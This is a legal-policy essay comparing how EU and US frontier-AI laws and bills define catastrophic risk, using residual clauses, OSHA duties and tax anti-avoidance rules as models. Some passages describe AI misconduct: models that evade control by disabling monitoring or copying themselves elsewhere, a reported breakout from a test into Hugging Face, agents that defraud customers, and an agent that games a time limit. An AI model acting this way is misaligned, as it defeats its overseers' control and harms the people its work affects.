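Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk before anything goes wrong. The Act's definition of systemic risk is open-ended, so companies need a way to decide which risks to look for. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, combines an open search for risks with a fixed list.

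In the open search, a company lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It considers what it knows about its own model and similar ones, along with information from the AI Office and other authorities. It then examines whether each risk is systemic, considering factors such as whether the harm could spread at scale, how fast it could develop and whether anyone could reverse it.

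The fixed list contains four risks that every signatory must assess whatever its own search finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks that a model carries out or makes easier
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

For every risk from either source, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The scenarios help the company study a risk but don't limit which risks it has to study. If it overlooks one way that a model could help an attacker, its assessment will be worse, but it still has to study the risk of cyberattacks.

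The list and the open search make up for each other's weaknesses. A company must assess the four listed risks whether or not it goes looking for them, so it gains less from not knowing about them. The open search can find harms that the Code's drafters overlooked, and it fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in all twelve company frameworks.

The faulty update that makes waterworks agents in 200 towns cancel their chlorine orders isn't a cyberattack, a weapon or manipulation, and it would count as loss of control only on a generous reading. The company could include it as a risk to public health through the open search, but only if somebody there thought of it. The Act also limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a mistake that a much simpler model could make just as easily might not qualify.

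The company conducts the open search itself, and every risk it finds adds work and may delay the release. Regulators can check whether it followed the procedure, but they can't easily tell whether it looked hard enough. Companies will probably put most of their effort into the four listed risks, because tests for them already exist and an omission would be obvious. As LawAI notes, signatories to the Code are meant to interpret each commitment by its purpose, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to a careless search.

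Companies don't have to sign the Code. The European Union describes such codes as having limited legal effect, although signatories may show compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments and will give them more trust in return. A company that doesn't sign must still assess systemic risks under the Act, but it has to show by other means that its assessment is good enough.

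## US frontier AI laws and bills: a harm threshold with listed routes

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, defines danger as a large enough harm that comes about through one of three listed routes. Neither Clause B nor the EU's definition of systemic risk requires a listed route. New York has copied the California definition, and a bill in Congress borrows most of it.

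### California's definition, clause by clause

The California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

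- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Material" presumably rules out remote possibilities, but the law sets no minimum probability. "Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened without it.

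The weapons route names kinds of weapon rather than particular agents, so it also covers newly invented nerve agents.

The route for autonomous conduct excludes anything a model does under meaningful supervision, however bad the result. If criminals direct a model through a cyberattack step by step, they are supervising it, and "cyber" isn't among the four kinds of weapon, so neither of the first two routes clearly applies. The list of crimes also omits arson and, more seriously, manslaughter. An AI agent that kills people may well do so as a side effect of some other task, whereas murder normally requires intent or something close to it, and the law doesn't specify how to attribute a state of mind to a model.

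The scope of the third route depends on the meaning of "evading", because the route requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If "evading" covered everything a model did that its user didn't want, every accident would count and the other routes would hardly be needed. On a more natural reading, a model evades control when it gets around a restriction that someone has put in place, for example by switching off its monitoring or copying itself to another company's servers.

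Suppose the waterworks agent runs on a frontier model, and its cancelled chlorine order makes 60 people seriously ill. The harm is above SB 53's threshold, but the risk of this accident isn't a catastrophic risk under the law. The agent didn't help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit any of the four crimes, and it didn't evade control, since the town had authorised it to cancel orders.

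The law also excludes some harms. One exclusion covers harm from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use the common defense that a competitor's model would have given the same help. The exclusion probably also doesn't apply when a model assembles scattered public facts into a working plan, if no public source contains anything like the plan. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. A third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, but the main definition already requires a material contribution.

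Legislators met opponents' concerns partly by specifying that falling share prices don't count as property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. However, they broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold, which was 100 deaths in an earlier analysis by the same committee.

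### The clause that SB 53 left out

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, could cover harms it did not list. It would have required developers to take safety steps before releasing their largest models, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The final text of SB 1047 listed three kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. A residual clause added other grave harms to public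 safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 53 has no residual clause. It also narrowed SB 1047's broad class of crimes to four named ones, and its condition of "limited" human oversight to no meaningful oversight. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models regardless of how people used them, so it doesn't explain why SB 53 left out the residual clause.

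### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened its registration portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties, plus independent audits.

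The original RAISE bill differed from California's law. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the bill's threshold as 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The bill listed two routes to that harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

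Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this complaint by aligning the Act with California's law. The final definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* have California's threshold, its three routes and the same exclusions for public information, federal activity and other software. The amendments lowered New York's casualty threshold and added a route for evading control, but removed the wider class of crimes.

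Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took its core from a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's threshold and most of its wording but changes the weapons route. It adds cyber weapons, which covers much of the human-directed hacking that SB 53 may miss. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that "is not publicly available", so the developer no longer has to decide who counts as an expert.

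Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been preparing another bill. Semafor reports that Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats". If the bill covers only those two threats, its list will be much shorter than California's.

### Does Anthropic's draft list three routes or four?

In October 2026, Politico reported that the AI company Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. The draft uses the term "enumerated risk" to limit when the government may seek to halt a model. Accounts differ on whether the term covers automated AI research.

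The confusion probably comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which listed four "Enumerated Risk categories": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate or amplify the other three (Anthropic, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* and the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) all give only three routes to halting a model under the October draft: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The two news stories rely on Politico, and the law firm may too, so these are not three independent confirmations. They do, however, describe the draft itself, unlike the June framework.

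AI research therefore does not appear to be a separate ground for halting a model, although the draft may still require developers to test for it. That would fit Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says automated research could amplify the other risks. But the June framework would have let an agency act on a significant risk of catastrophic harm in any of the four categories. Under the draft as reported, the government would have to connect a model that rapidly improves other models to an imminent biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control before halting it.

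| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS Act, for halting a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four | The same four and cyber | Biological |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | Without meaningful oversight | Without meaningful oversight, or using a cyber weapon the model helped with | Yes |
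| Other crimes | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | As SB 53 | None reported |
| Evading control | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual clause | Yes | No | No | None reported |

### Four incidents

Four hypothetical incidents show the practical effect of these differences. In each, the developer could have foreseen a material risk of the incident, so the only question is whether the definition covers it.

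Trading agents cause a market crash by selling shares and bonds in response to one another's sales. Every trade is lawful and within the limits the banks have set. Shares lose $30 billion in value and bonds lose $3 billion.

In one hypothetical case, an engineer supervises an agent that balances a region's electricity supply. The agent misreads a sensor, and the engineer approves its plan. The region loses power during a heatwave, and eighty people die.

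*Small thefts.* A company tells an agent to increase its income from fees and never checks how it does so. Over a year, without breaking into any computer, the agent tricks 10 million customers into paying $200 each for services that don't exist, a total of $2 billion.

*An unlisted weapon.* A model gives an armed group expert help building a swarm of drones that carry ordinary explosives. The group itself directs the attack and kills 200 people.

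| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS Act, for halting a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Arguable, under the residual clause | No | No | No |
| Blackout | Probably, under the residual clause | No | No | No |
| Small thefts | Probably, as a crime with limited oversight | Only if they count as a single incident | Only if they count as a single incident | No |
| Unlisted weapon | Probably, under the residual clause | No | No | No |

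The crash falls outside California's law, even if falling bond prices count as a loss of property, because lawful trading within set limits isn't one of the three listed routes. SB 1047's residual clause covered harms to public safety and security, which may not include a purely financial loss. The argument for including the crash would be stronger if it had forced hospitals to close.

In the blackout, the autonomous route doesn't cover the agent's conduct because an engineer was supervising it. It wouldn't cover the conduct without the engineer either, because misreading a sensor is neither a cyberattack nor one of the four crimes. The original RAISE bill might have covered a grossly negligent agent working alone, but not an ordinary mistake. SB 1047's residual clause seems much more likely to cover 80 deaths, although courts often interpret such clauses in light of the items listed before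 them.

The thefts follow a listed route, since theft by false pretence is theft. But the California law doesn't define "single incident". A prosecutor could argue that the thefts were one incident because they involved one agent, one instruction and one method, while the developer could argue that 10 million payments spread over a year were not. The original RAISE definition, as Mondaq describes it, didn't require a single incident, so by changing it, its backers accidentally or deliberately gave up a way to cover small harms that add up.

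The drones are expert-made weapons, but not of a listed kind, so they fall outside the definition while people direct them. If they had selected and attacked people without human supervision, the killings might have counted as murder under the autonomous route. A chlorine attack planned with a model's expert help would fall under SB 53, but it would not be grounds for halting the model under AEGIS, whose only listed weapons are biological.

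These incidents were chosen to test the gaps, so they don't show how much of the total danger the definitions miss. Many experts worry most about an engineered pandemic, a large autonomous cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer, and all three follow listed routes.

### Notice, focus and limits on power

Hochul's complaint about the original RAISE bill was essentially that it didn't give developers fair notice of what it required, and experience with cybersecurity law supports her point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal for leaving "severe risk" undefined, even though duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on the term. It compares the proposal with a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable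 "critical" incident.

Listing routes removes only some of the uncertainty. The Institute also observes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or a model's ability to help with weapons, both of which are on California's list. A company may know that it has to consider biological weapons but not whether its model's help counts as "expert-level".

Listing routes also helps developers focus on a few dangers. Anthropic chose its categories because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. With a harm threshold alone, a developer might have to plan for a hospital chain that relies on its model and gives 60 patients the wrong dose. Medical regulators and product liability law already deal with such accidents, and a team that had to prepare for all of them would have less time to prepare for pandemics.

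The argument about government power is more specific to the United States. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Pentagon had already banned the company in February. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He added that even people who take safety seriously might want to weaken those two powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a company could easily abuse them. Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his comments alongside harsher ones.

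A list of routes is one way to limit that power, but a president with a grudge could still misuse a listed route by claiming that a company's model is about to evade control. Time limits, published reasons and quick access to a judge also make abuse harder, and they don't require anyone to predict how the next disaster will happen.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the named critics of Anthropic's draft attacked the burden of proof and the override of state law rather than the list of routes. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that it would make it even harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatens all humanity. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, came closest to the question of routes when he said the draft was weaker than some state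 laws in several ways, including the types of risk it covered.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October that the harm threshold came directly from California law and didn't remove companies' liability or the government's other tools, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" thresholds. The draft also drew criticism for covering too many companies. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), on the Russian news site iXBT, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the draft's lower bar for counting as a frontier developer could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. A list of harms would do little to solve that problem.

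In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a reply to Cimino, that the attack "would not trigger anything" without meeting the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This claim is too strong, because each law or bill has separate rules on which incidents developers must report.

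Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over it is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it did not meet this requirement. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the attack was reportable on this ground depends on how the agents got out. The FRONTIER Act does not require death or injury, so loss of control is reportable by itself. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz's criticism therefore applies more to SB 53 than to the bill he was criticising.

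Delay is a more lasting problem, because nobody can add a route without a new statute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, but these concern which models and developers the law covers, not the routes, and the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "lacks updateability" even though its own text states that it may go out of date. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them or change the routes. By contrast, the European Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III if they fall within the annex's eight areas.

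When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as technology develops, and in its June framework it expected the set of covered risks to change. But Bullock found almost no rulemaking power in the October draft.

Omissions matter more when lawmakers copy each other's definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share core elements, which are inspiring a possible federal bill. Companies benefit because they have one definition to learn. But when California, New York and Congress all use nearly the same routes, a harm missing from one law is likely to be missing from the others.

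### Planning for a risk and stopping a model

In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the term "catastrophic risk" determines what developers must plan for and disclose. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. Neither law lets officials stop a model because it poses a catastrophic risk.

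An over-inclusive definition adds relatively little work here. If SB 53 covered the blackout, a developer would have to assess one more danger and write some more pages. Without that coverage, the law gives nobody at the company a reason to look for the danger. The omission also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned the Attorney General about the electricity agent would have to rely on another provision or on California's general whistleblower law.

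The FRONTIER Act uses the same definition for planning and for emergency shutdowns. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out how a shutdown would work:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending.
2. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
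3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

The government can stop a model in the first weeks without a final order, so it can act while the evidence is still incomplete. But it couldn't use this power in the blackout case, even if the electricity agent were about to repeat its mistake in another region. The risk would be imminent and above the threshold, but no listed route would apply. An independent auditor who noticed the danger would have no duty under the Act to refer it to the Secretary.

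Before any suspension under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and followed a listed route. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the department would also have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to its view. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

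Cimino defended court approval as a safeguard against abuse and compared it with how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He accepted that the standard for approval mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. If a judge could issue such an order within hours, that would address much of Mowshowitz's concern about speed, but it wouldn't address the concern about unlisted harms.

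Those harms matter more if the bill also blocks other ways to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal body can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. On its face, that leaves other federal powers available for the blackout, because the blackout isn't a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Calvin feared that it would also block state suspensions. Cimino said that national security powers and export controls would remain, and promised clearer language on the states' role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

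Anthropic's June framework would also let an agency act when evidence is missing, an option that doesn't depend on routes in the same way. Three of its four grounds for action were of this kind: a developer hadn't published the required reports, its evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough, or the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. It wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, although the missing evidence would still concern only the enumerated risks.

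New York may soon have to choose between these approaches. Hochul is considering adding emergency "kill switches" for advanced models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). If legislators reused the RAISE definition for that power, officials could stop a model that was evading its developer's control and threatening more than 50 lives. The definition would not cover a model that remained under its developer's control but threatened as many lives by making the mistake that caused the blackout.

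## Drafting tools that combine lists with general clauses

A drafter can add a general clause to a list to cover some of what the list misses while keeping much of its certainty. SB 1047 did this with its residual clause. Lawmakers have used residual clauses and several related tools for decades in criminal law, workplace safety and tax, and the resulting disputes show where each one tends to fail.

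### Residual clauses

Suppose the town council extends Clause A, so that the agent needs approval before it "opens a valve, changes the chlorine dosing, stops a pump or takes any other action that affects the water supply". The new words seem to cover cancelling the chlorine order, since that affects the water supply, but a court might disagree under the canon of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When general words follow a list of specific things, this canon of interpretation limits the general words to things similar to those on the list. The three listed actions all involve operating equipment at the plant, which emailing a supplier to cancel an order does not.

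The canon helped John Yates, a Florida fisherman, get his conviction overturned. In 2007 an officer found undersized red grouper on his boat and told him to bring them to port as evidence, but Yates had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors used a law enacted after the Enron scandal, which forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Although a fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2015 by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority concluded that "tangible object", coming after "record" and "document", covers only objects used to record or preserve information, such as hard drives. They reasoned that if it covered every physical object, Congress would not have needed to mention records and documents.

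Justice Elena Kagan (2015), writing for the four dissenters in *Yates v. United States*, replied that the term "tangible object" is "broad, but clear" and has its everyday meaning. Both readings are defensible, which should worry a drafter. A company that reads a residual clause narrowly may turn out to be right, and the dispute can take years to resolve, as it did in *Yates*, where it took eight years to settle whether a fish was a tangible object under the statute.

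Drafters can weaken the canon by putting the general description before the examples, since courts normally apply the canon when the general words come last. They can also specify how an unlisted case must resemble the listed ones, as SB 1047 did by requiring comparable severity. If the council wrote "any other action that could do comparable damage to the water supply", a court would compare results rather than methods, and the cancelled order would be much more likely to qualify.

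### The residual clause that failed

Four months after its decision in Yates's case, the Supreme Court struck down a residual clause. The Armed Career Criminal Act raises the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from at most 10 years to at least 15 if the offender has three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes that use explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and prosecutors argued that the residual clause covered it.

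In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), six justices held that two features together made the clause too vague. One was that judges had to assess the crime in general instead of what the defendant had done, by imagining the "ordinary case" of the crime and how it would turn out. Nothing in the Act settled which version of a crime was ordinary. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, for example, the majority had pictured a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while the dissent pictured a homeowner shouting from a window and a burglar running away.

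The other feature was uncertainty about how much risk was enough. The four named crimes should have served as a benchmark, but the risk can vary even within one of them. An extortionist may threaten someone in person or post a letter threatening to reveal a secret. Justice Antonin Scalia had compared the clause to a list of colours that names fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue, then adds any others that "involve shades of red". Including navy blue makes it unclear what counts as red. The Court had interpreted the clause in four cases since 2007 and used a different test each time.

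A civil safety standard need not share the first feature. Clause B concerns a particular action by a particular agent, and an engineer can check how much chlorine is in the tank. The Court wrote that it does not generally doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. But a standard for AI models before release comes closer to the problem, because a developer deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a serious risk has to imagine how people will use it and what will follow, which is similar to imagining an ordinary burglary. The definition would be safer if it tied the judgement to specified tests or a described deployment.

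Drafters can easily reproduce the second feature by accident. If the council ended Clause A with "or otherwise presents a serious risk to the water supply", a judge would have to work out how much risk the clause requires from a list that includes opening a valve, which is usually harmless. The council could avoid this by listing only clearly dangerous actions, or by stating the required level of risk as a number.

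The Court also rejected the argument that a vague clause is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls under it. It had once struck down a ban on unreasonable grocery prices, even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. A regulator therefore can't defend a vague AI clause by pointing out that it would cover an engineered pandemic.

The more lenient vagueness test for civil business regulation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, noted that the Court has struck down vague laws that were not penal, even though he counted civil fines as penal.

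### General duties

A general duty is an obligation that applies alongside specific rules. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has detailed rules on machinery, ladders, toxic chemicals and other hazards. It also enforces the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. A congressional committee explained in 1970 that the clause would protect employees in circumstances so unusual that no rule yet covered them. Mondaq's *OSHA Changes Over The Past Half-Century* gives heat, ergonomics and workplace violence as current examples.

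On 24 February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, and she died. No OSHA rule covered work with killer whales. In a letter about the case, OSHA (2012) explained that it had cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for the danger from the whales and under existing rules for other dangers, including the risk of a fall.

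To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA has to establish four elements.

| Element | Evidence against SeaWorld |
|---|---|
| An activity or condition at work presented a hazard | Trainers worked in close contact with killer whales |
| The employer or its industry recognised the hazard | Training manuals, incident reports and three earlier deaths |
| The hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm | Brancheau's death |
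| A feasible measure would eliminate or materially reduce it | After the death, SeaWorld itself kept trainers behind barriers or at a distance from Tilikum |

SeaWorld argued that it had no fair notice that it would need such measures. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). It found that the danger was preventable and that SeaWorld could have anticipated measures it had already used after other incidents, so the company had notice from its own experience even though the text did not provide it. The court also stressed that the duty is not strict liability. OSHA must show that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have taken the precaution.

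This reasoning would fit the case of an AI developer whose own tests showed a model breaking out of its test environment. The developer would have recognised the hazard, so a regulator wouldn't need a rule about that kind of escape. But much of the evidence against SeaWorld came from its own records. An employer that kept no incident reports would have been harder to cite, although knowledge elsewhere in the industry also counts. With a new kind of AI hazard, there may be no such knowledge anywhere.

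General duties also have gaps. In 1984 the same court considered a company that barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high lead exposure unless they were sterilised. It held that the general duty clause didn't apply, because the clause concerns physical working conditions and not an employer's policies.

The penalty for breaking a general duty can also be low. OSHA proposed a $70,000 penalty for SeaWorld, but the judge who first heard the case reduced it to $7,000, partly because no specific rule existed and there was no evidence that the company knew it was acting illegally. Like the lighter sentences under the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, a lower penalty leaves some reason to prefer an action that the list omits.

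An agency can also narrow a general duty without a change in the statute. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in his SeaWorld dissent that Congress had never meant the general duty clause to cover the normal activities of sports and entertainment. In the Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA provisionally agreed and proposed to stop using the clause against hazards that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and cannot be eliminated without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA estimated that this would affect only about 1,500 employees. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, objected to any such limit in its *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule*. OSHA had not finalised the change by June 2026.

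The same exception in an AI standard could nullify the duty, because a developer could argue that the danger of misuse is inherent in any general-purpose model. OSHA's legal reasoning relied on the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a matter of great national importance. An agency that stopped a leading AI model under a short general clause would probably face an objection based on that doctrine.

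### Anti-avoidance rules

Some taxpayers pay professionals to look for gaps in the law, so tax law has well-developed rules against deliberate bypass. The UK's general anti-abuse rule, or GAAR, covers arrangements entered into since July 2013. The *Finance Act 2013* (2013) sets out two steps. First, it must be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes. Second, the arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions concerned.

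Lawyers call the second step the double reasonableness test. A judge who dislikes a scheme must still ask whether anybody could reasonably defend it. If nine experienced advisers think a scheme goes too far but a tenth has a respectable argument in its favour, the scheme will probably pass. The Act also gives a non-exhaustive list of circumstances to consider, such as whether the scheme has contrived steps or exploits a shortcoming in the law.

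This general test applies only to the taxes on an exhaustive list. VAT is not on the list, and extending the list requires legislation. *Meaning of "tax arrangements" and "abusive"*, from the current text of the Act, records an addition made by a 2023 statute.

The tax authority, HMRC, has the burden of proof. Before acting, it must normally refer a scheme to a panel of independent specialists, three of whom usually give an opinion within 60 days of receiving all the material, according to *Dirty dozen*, an update from the Scottish accountants' institute, ICAS. Courts must take the opinion into account but needn't follow it.

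Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions. At least 80 percent concerned contrived employment schemes, many of which let the owners of small companies take money out tax-free. HMRC had used the panel's opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices to taxpayers, so one opinion could settle the treatment of a scheme sold to hundreds of people. The penalty is up to 60 percent of the tax advantage. By April 2019 every referral had ended in HMRC's favour, but HMRC chooses the cases, so this record is weak evidence of how the rule would work in a difficult one. Tax Adviser complained that advisers learn little from near-identical opinions about which schemes count as abusive.

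The rule has not ended such schemes. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns another form of disguised pay. The rule may still have persuaded many advisers to drop schemes before selling them, but nobody can count the dropped schemes.

US courts developed the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

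In 2018, the telecommunications group Liberty Global tested the limits of the economic substance doctrine. Congress had just reformed the taxation of foreign profits, and the group planned a restructuring around a gap between the starting dates of two provisions, as Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains. In April 2026, an appeals court ruled against the group by two votes to one. Liberty Global lost a $2.4 billion deduction and incurred a 40 percent penalty, according to the National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026).

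Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps of its plan did not meaningfully change its economic position, according to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026). Some steps were basic business transactions, which the economic substance doctrine normally leaves alone. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* points out that the court applied the doctrine anyway because it judged the plan as a whole. A safety standard could similarly require an agent's linked actions to be judged together.

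Someone then has to decide where a plan begins and ends. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies to define the scope of a transaction carefully. Davis Polk thinks the decision offers no meaningful guidance, and courts still disagree about how to decide when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The decision also came eight years after the transaction. That delay is tolerable for a tax refund because the government can keep or recover the money, but a later ruling can't undo the harm to a town that went a week without safe water.

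Suppose the council adopted a rule like the UK's for its waterworks. An agent that cut off a district for 23 hours at a time to stay under Clause B's 24-hour limit would almost certainly breach it. The cancelled chlorine order is a harder case, because anyone reading the log would conclude that the agent wanted to save money. In the three-action model, though, the agent would have cut the dose if doing so hadn't carried a penalty, so avoiding the rule influenced its choice. An investigator who could examine its scoring might reasonably conclude that avoidance was one of its main purposes. The UK wording helps because it depends on what an outsider could conclude and doesn't require proof of anyone's thoughts. But the rule would not cover a new employee who cancelled the order by mistake.

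### Examples, presumptions and safe harbours

Some tools make a general clause easier to use instead of extending a list. They leave different kinds of delay.

| Tool | Possible wording for the waterworks | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative list | Dangerous actions include stopping all the main pumps at once | Until somebody decides whether an unlisted action counts |
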